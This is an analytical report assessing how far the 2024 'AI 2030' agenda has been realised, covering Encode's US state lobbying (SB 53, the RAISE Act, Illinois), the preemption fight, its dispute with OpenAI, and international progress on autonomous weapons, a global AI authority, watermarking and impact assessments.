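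The three laws come closest to AI 2030 on evaluation, since large developers must at least publish how they assess catastrophic risks and what they found. On tracking, New York and Illinois register companies, but nobody has to report a training run as it happens. The laws mostly leave out liability. State attorneys general can fine a developer for hiding information or breaking its own framework, but none of the laws gives victims a new right to sue, so someone harmed by a frontier model would still have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

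Phillips-Robins and Singer also point out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act explains what officials should do with the risk reports they receive. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that states often lack the experts to enforce such laws and the security to handle the labs' sensitive information, so Encode now also works on how California and New York implement theirs.

### Would SB 53 have passed anyway?

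Encode's role is easiest to confirm in California, where the legislature's analyses list it as a sponsor of both bills. For New York and Illinois, the main evidence is Encode's website, where it says it "helped pass" both laws and joined Pritzker at the Illinois signing. Dougherty, reporting on that ceremony, credits Wisor and does not mention Encode.

Even in California, it's hard to know how much difference Encode made. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Qureshi put to Revanur the sceptic's case that SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047 and passed after new reasoning models had already alarmed people. Revanur accepted much of this, saying that SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory" and that its sponsors had to give up the audits, which had been central to the bill.

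Revanur's main reply was that SB 1047 had made SB 53 possible. She said the first campaign had brought together labour unions and Hollywood actors, got legislators used to the idea of regulating frontier models and led Newsom to convene his expert group. The order of events supports this, since Newsom set up the group after vetoing SB 1047 and Wiener built SB 53 on its report. But this is a better argument for SB 1047's influence than for Encode's, since Encode was one of three sponsors. Revanur also acknowledged that SB 1047 may have made things worse in some ways by being too aggressive too soon.

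Her other example is SB 53's coverage of models that a company uses internally and hasn't released. She said this stayed in the bill primarily because Encode and its allies resisted industry attempts to remove it. This matters because the most capable models are often not public. The sponsors had also wanted companies to publish their assessments of the risks from these models, as the July version would have required, but the final version only has them send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

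Qureshi also asked whether a weak law in California might become the model for everyone else. Revanur pointed to Illinois, whose legislature had passed its audit requirement the day before. She said governors find it easier to act once another state has withstood the lobbying. But one state's law can also weaken another's, as when New York used California's SB 53 as the template for rewriting its own stronger bill.

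### Deepfakes and nuclear weapons

Two of Encode's other claimed successes partly match demands in AI 2030. Encode says it helped pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed. The act makes deepfake pornography a federal crime. It targets the people who share such images, which the agenda does not, and it does not address the agenda's demands on labelling or political deepfakes.

Encode also seems to have kept the agenda's demand on free speech in mind. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, checks how each child safety bill would affect free speech before the group decides whether to support it.

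On weapons, Encode claims credit for a provision in the US defence act for fiscal year 2025. It says the provision makes it official policy that AI must never compromise nuclear safeguards and that a nuclear launch must always require "positive human action by the President". The rule is sensible but much narrower than the treaty AI 2030 demands. It binds only the US and applies only to nuclear weapons, which no government is known to want to let a machine control. It does not cover the attack drones that AI 2030 uses as its example.

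Encode also says it secured language in a Senate report on defence spending for fiscal 2026. The report directs DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to prioritise research on making AI reliable and understandable before the military deploys it. AI 2030 called for a global institute to do this kind of research.

### The fight over federal preemption

AI 2030 asked national governments to regulate AI. It did not anticipate that Encode would soon be trying to stop Congress from overriding state laws. Federal preemption, in which a US law blocks or replaces state laws on the same subject, would threaten every state law described above.

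Supporters of preemption argue that companies can't reasonably follow fifty different sets of rules. In 2025 they tried and failed twice to get Congress to ban state AI regulation, once with a ten-year moratorium. That December, Trump issued an executive order promising federal rules and draft legislation. Phillips-Robins and Singer thought the administration could do little to block state laws without Congress. They noted that the feared patchwork of state laws had not appeared for frontier models, because New York had closely copied California's rules.

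Encode says it "built and still run[s]" the coalition against preemption, but Revanur, speaking to 80,000 Hours, shared the credit with allies such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group. The coalition includes religious and family-minded conservatives, mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths, and singers who fear voice cloning. Adam Billen, who co-wrote AI 2030, runs monthly calls for hundreds of allies.

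Encode objects to weak federal rules, not to federal rules in general. Revanur said her side would negotiate only over something stronger than the existing state laws, and that those laws give it the leverage to insist. Encode also doesn't oppose all preemption. It sponsored SB 53, which stops California's cities and counties from passing their own rules on frontier models.

On 16 September 2026, while the Senate was working on a federal framework, Encode and 19 other organisations sent its leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They cited that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents and asked for safety standards set and enforced by the government, not the companies, as well as mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. These requests are closer to AI 2030 than anything the states have passed. Several of the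 agenda's supporters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Design It For Us, also signed the letter.

### The dispute with OpenAI

Encode's most public fight was over how an AI company is owned, which none of AI 2030's demands deals with. OpenAI began as a non-profit and wanted to restructure its business as a for-profit company. Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued. Encode filed an amicus brief (a submission from an outside party) in the case and co-led a campaign called Not For Private Gain. It now says it "improved the outcome" by helping to preserve non-profit governance and get more money for the OpenAI Foundation. Many others had raised the same concerns, and Delaware's attorney general reviewed the plan, so it is unclear how much Encode affected the result.

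In late summer 2025, while legislators were negotiating the final text of SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home during dinner. OpenAI also served Encode at its corporate address. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that serving a general counsel personally was "very much nonstandard". Her staff worried that OpenAI would get hold of their messages with legislators. She also said that OpenAI was lobbying against SB 53 at the time, although it no longer formally opposed the bill.

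OpenAI described the subpoena as "routine litigation", and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the company in a public thread. The defense has some merit, since Encode had chosen to take part in the lawsuit and a party to a case can reasonably ask who is working with its opponent. Revanur herself said in a statement at the time that it was reasonable for OpenAI to have concerns about collusion. But that doesn't explain why the company needed to send a deputy to Calvin's home. Still, the timing alone can't show that OpenAI meant to intimidate supporters of SB 53, because the lawsuit was also reaching a decisive stage.

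Qureshi thought Revanur's statement, in which she also said OpenAI wanted to be "a force for good", read like an attempt to appease the company. Revanur answered that she had wanted to make the incident public without ruling out working with OpenAI later. She feels that events have proved her at least partly right. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, including the audits, which Qureshi said the company had opposed during the debate on SB 53. Revanur mostly credited OpenAI's employees and the failure of its earlier political strategy for this change.

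### From student network to professional advocates

The group's name changed gradually from Encode Justice to Encode. The Guardian called it "Encode" in its 2024 article on the veto, but California's legislature still listed it as Encode Justice in September 2025. Not long before AI 2030 came out, Revanur told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that she chose the original name because it was about building justice into technology from the start, and that it "still holds true".

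Encode now lists ten staff, most of them in Washington, in place of its student volunteers. Revanur is president, and Billen and Sunny Gandhi are co-executive directors, so three of the agenda's five authors still lead the group. Several of their colleagues came from politics or law. Seve Christian, who directs Encode's California work, was previously the lead legislative staffer on SB 53.

Revanur told 80,000 Hours that it had been very hard to turn unpaid students' work into political results. She said they could flood a member of Congress with calls, but the benefits didn't justify the work of organising them. She also prefers to let people with a direct stake, such as bereaved parents, speak for themselves. Her approach is a reasonable answer to doubts about whether Encode Justice could represent "millions of young people", but it means that an agenda written in young people's name now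 depends on a small group of professionals.

Encode's priorities have moved towards catastrophic risk. On its website, the group warns that AI could enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode liberty and escape human control. None of the eight "recent wins" listed there concerns biased algorithms, the problem Revanur founded the group to fight. She still cares about everyday harms, and says she is looking for political candidates who take catastrophic risk seriously and also have ambitious plans for job losses and child safety. But she is now particularly worried about biological attacks, and about advanced AI giving a future president too much power. To counter that power, she wants courts and legislatures to adopt AI faster.

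Encode's funders now include the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Archewell Foundation. Encode says it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) focused on Encode's liberal donors and its staff's past work for Democrats, and suggested both should make conservatives wary of its campaigns in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Encode and the Secure AI Project had hired lobbyists in all three states before Republican legislators introduced AI safety bills. In Nebraska, the two groups spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying between January and mid-March 2026.

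Billen replied that Encode is non-partisan and works with policymakers in both parties. He has a point, since the bills would mainly require AI companies to publish safety plans, which does not seem left-wing. The donors' politics are a weak reason to reject the bills. It is fairer to criticize Encode's methods. It gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, days before he introduced a bill that it supported. He may well have planned to introduce it anyway, but Encode would surely be suspicious if an AI company made a similar donation. The two groups also ran a campaign in Tennessee called Tennesseans for AI Safety from offices in Washington and San Francisco, which seems at odds with Revanur's wish to let people speak for themselves.

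## What has become of the demands left to others?

Encode has worked almost entirely in the US, so AI 2030's international demands, and many of its domestic ones, have depended on other people. Some of those people had started work before the agenda came out, and there is no evidence that it influenced what they did afterwards. Its authors told reporters in 2024 which demands they thought were realistic, and enough has happened since to check their forecasts.

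### Autonomous weapons

In 2024 the South China Morning Post gave the weapons treaty as an example of a goal with "a clearer path to realisation", since governments could model it on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Talks under that convention had already begun. In 2023 its member states had asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the Dutch chair produced a draft and kept revising it. In September 2025, Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate from this draft, and a year later more than 70 were ready to do so.

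The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) complained that the report understated the group's progress, but called it a good enough basis for negotiations. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions express governments' views but aren't binding.

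The convention's members then met in Geneva in November to decide whether to start negotiating. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them by video to work towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

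*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the negotiating text shrank. Most states had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but that wasn't enough because the convention works by consensus. By Thursday evening, all the proposal's main parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates haven't agreed on. On Friday somebody suggested a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed to know what that was. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both were gone. The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

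They have two years to draft it, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames both Russia and the US for weakening the agreement. Løvold also blames both, but the evidence against Russia is more specific. He says the US helped weaken the text during the week, but it was Russia that refused the final wording.

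Governments now have a mandate to write something about autonomous weapons, but not a ban on creating, making or deploying them. Meeting AI 2030's deadline is still technically possible. If the members agreed on a binding protocol in 2028, it would take effect six months after 20 states accepted it. But Russia and the US can each veto it again.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Governments have done this before, with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Each of those treaties has more than 100 members, but Russia and the US have joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make the weapons less acceptable, and it could be much stricter than one that needs Russia's consent. But it would not bind Russia, and AI 2030 took its main example of these weapons from Russia's war in Ukraine.

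### The global authority

Revanur expected a global authority to take years and meet resistance from governments, and so far she has been right. The UN has set up two bodies, but neither can make rules or inspect anyone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives all countries the same evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives them somewhere to discuss it. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that the Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The panel presented a preliminary report the same day, warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities.

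Governments have become more interested in AI. In the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 delegations talked about AI, compared with five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations raised AI than climate change.

On 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with "independent, credible oversight", as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) put it. That falls short of AI 2030's proposal, because a framework need not include an authority with powers of its own. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

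Two days later, a General Assembly committee voted on a much more modest text, which affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI in development and dealt with support for the panel and the Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that it passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Russia introduced the draft, and the US, the UK and the European Union objected. Many of the objections were procedural, so the 57 votes against shouldn't be counted as opposition to global AI rules. The EU, for instance, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before talks on it had properly started. But if governments can't agree on a text about holding discussions, they're unlikely to agree soon on one about enforcement.

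Funding is also a problem. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money that poorer countries would need to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue. AI 2030 called for enforcement with "multilateral buy-in", which is difficult to get when some countries can't afford to take part.

Smaller groups have moved faster but have promised little. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported that month. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. At a meeting with President Trump in September, leading executives signed an agreement that mostly leaves companies to regulate themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent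 oversight of AI risks* (2026). Revanur had rejected self-regulation in TIME.

The authority's most unusual power would have been to monitor the movement of large-scale computing hardware around the world. No international body does this. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, recommends that Europe develop hardware tracking and tamper-evident records so that it can act as a trusted third party between other powers. US export controls restrict where advanced chips can go, but one government runs them for its own strategic reasons, and other countries can't use them to find out who is training what.

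The authority's other powers are missing as well. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. These are the central safety standards that AI 2030 wanted the authority to set. Without them, an international body would have nothing to enforce, even if governments were willing to create one.

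Mary Robinson, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, some of AI 2030's best-known supporters, have since signed a less ambitious statement from The Elders (a group of former world leaders) and their allies. *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* calls for governments to regulate AI companies, for a "more inclusive global dialogue" and for an essential role for the UN, but not for a global authority. The four may still want one, since a short statement with many signatories has to leave things out, and this one covers weapons, surveillance and the environment in a few paragraphs.

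Young people have also made proposals through the UN. More than 600 met in New York on 12 August 2026 and put forward a declaration on AI governance. The declaration will guide some of the UN's digital initiatives, according to JURIST's *UN youth advocates convene to discuss AI policies*. That gives it a more direct route into the UN than AI 2030 had, although the UN can still ignore it.

### Was Drago right about the US and China?

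In 2024, Luke Drago thought the US and China were ready to cooperate on catastrophic risk. He told the South China Morning Post that the two governments had been talking about AI alignment more often and in more depth, which he found encouraging, "though more really must and can be done".

The best evidence for his view came six months later, in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks continued under Trump, though it had been far from certain that they would. Axios reported in September 2026 that the US had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were necessary. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved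 in military decisions made with AI.

Voice of America found that this last agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Trump gave no details of the guardrails either. So Drago correctly identified a subject the two governments were willing to discuss, even as they competed over chips and models. But they haven't agreed on limits for frontier models or on a way to check each other's compliance, and a promise about human involvement barely constrains either government while each can decide for itself what counts as involvement. A few days after the Shenzhen talks, the US was helping to weaken the text on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

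### The research institute and the retraining fund

Nobody has built the international AI safety laboratory that AI 2030 compared to CERN. The Centre for Future Generations has proposed a European "CERN for AI" to develop trustworthy general-purpose models, stimulate European innovation and reduce dependence on foreign technology, whereas AI 2030 described scientists from everywhere working on a shared problem. The EU has separately announced a Resource for AI Science in Europe, which is meant to help scientists use AI rather than to make AI safe.

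A network of national AI safety institutes does exist. Revanur and colleagues called the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit in 2023, a "powerful springboard for governance". This was a fair judgement. The UK and the US announced AI safety institutes around the time of that summit, and at the Seoul summit, days after AI 2030's release, ten countries and the EU agreed to have such institutes work together. The institutes share methods and test models, but companies still own the models, and China isn't a member.

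The British and US institutes have also moved away from the agenda's idea of safety. AI 2030 called for an institute that would make models more equitable as well as more controllable. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later.

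The global retraining fund seems to have made the least progress. No government or international organisation appears to have created one. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power, and the final declaration included a call for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. These measures might help start-ups there, but they wouldn't retrain workers who had lost their jobs to AI.

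The need for retraining is still uncertain. In August 2026 the International Labour Organization estimated that 6.1% of the jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 were in the categories most exposed to AI, JURIST reports. If a tenth of the exposed jobs disappeared, 5.6 million young people would be out of work. That is far below the 800 million displaced workers of all ages that Gandhi had cited as a possibility for 2030. The two figures measure different things, and even the lower one would justify a fund, but it makes the fund look less urgent to governments with other expenses.

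### Labels and chatbots

Adam Billen told Quach in 2024 that watermarking AI output was becoming "relatively common sense". He was right, but Trump revoked the measure he pointed to, President Biden's executive order on AI, on his first day back in office. China, the EU and California went ahead with watermarking instead.

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, are probably the closest match to AI 2030's demand. They require a label that people can see or hear, and hidden data in the file that identifies the provider. Platforms must check uploads for that data and warn users about content that seems to be synthetic. But a user can ask for a copy without the visible label, and the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. This record-keeping fits awkwardly with AI 2030's demand, which was meant to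 let people remain anonymous.

In the EU, the AI Act's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose it. Companies must also mark AI output in a form that software can detect. EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to give companies until 2 December to do this for generators already on the market, so it's too early to know how well the marks work. People watching a video also won't know it has a machine-readable mark unless the platform displays a warning.

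California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to meeting the request for labels that identify the model. It requires large providers to embed their system's name and version in the images, video and audio it generates. The legislature postponed the law's start from January to August 2026. New York comes closest to requiring AI 2030's "continuous" notice that a user is talking to a machine. Since November 2025, AI companions there have had to remind users of this at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The European rule matters more for an ordinary customer-service call, which was Billen's example.

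### Political advertising

Billen's other forecast has proved less accurate. He saw "some movement" on political advertising in Senator Amy Klobuchar's bill to require disclaimers on AI-generated political ads. A Senate committee had approved the bill the day before AI 2030 came out, but the full Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write new rules on AI in campaign ads.

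More than half of US states now have laws on election deepfakes, but these are vulnerable in court, as the rulings against California and Montana showed. A less ambitious California law, in force since January 2025, comes closer to what AI 2030 asked for. It requires political committees to state when they have used AI to make or substantially alter an ad. It doesn't cover anonymous individuals who share fake videos, but AI 2030 probably didn't either.

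Billen seems to have underestimated how different his two examples were. A labelling law regulates how a company builds its product, while a law on political ads regulates what a speaker says during an election, when US courts are especially protective of speech.

### Impact assessments

Impact assessments looked promising at the time, though the authors made no public forecast about them. On 17 May 2024, the day after AI 2030's release, Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 24-205. It required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to do yearly assessments of the risk of discrimination. No other US state had gone as far, although companies would have had to give the assessments only to the attorney general on request, not to the public.

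The law never took effect. Legislators first delayed it from February to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which drops the impact assessments. The new law is due to start in January 2027 and relies on telling people when an automated system has contributed to a decision against them. Losing the assessments is a real setback for the agenda, but AI 2030 left out notice to people such as rejected job applicants, and the new law includes it.

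The EU has kept its impact assessments but postponed them to 2 December 2027. They were due in August 2026, along with most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The duty will fall mainly on public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that screens applicants with AI won't have to do an assessment. Public authorities will have to publish a summary of their findings in an EU database, which partly meets the demand for public assessments.
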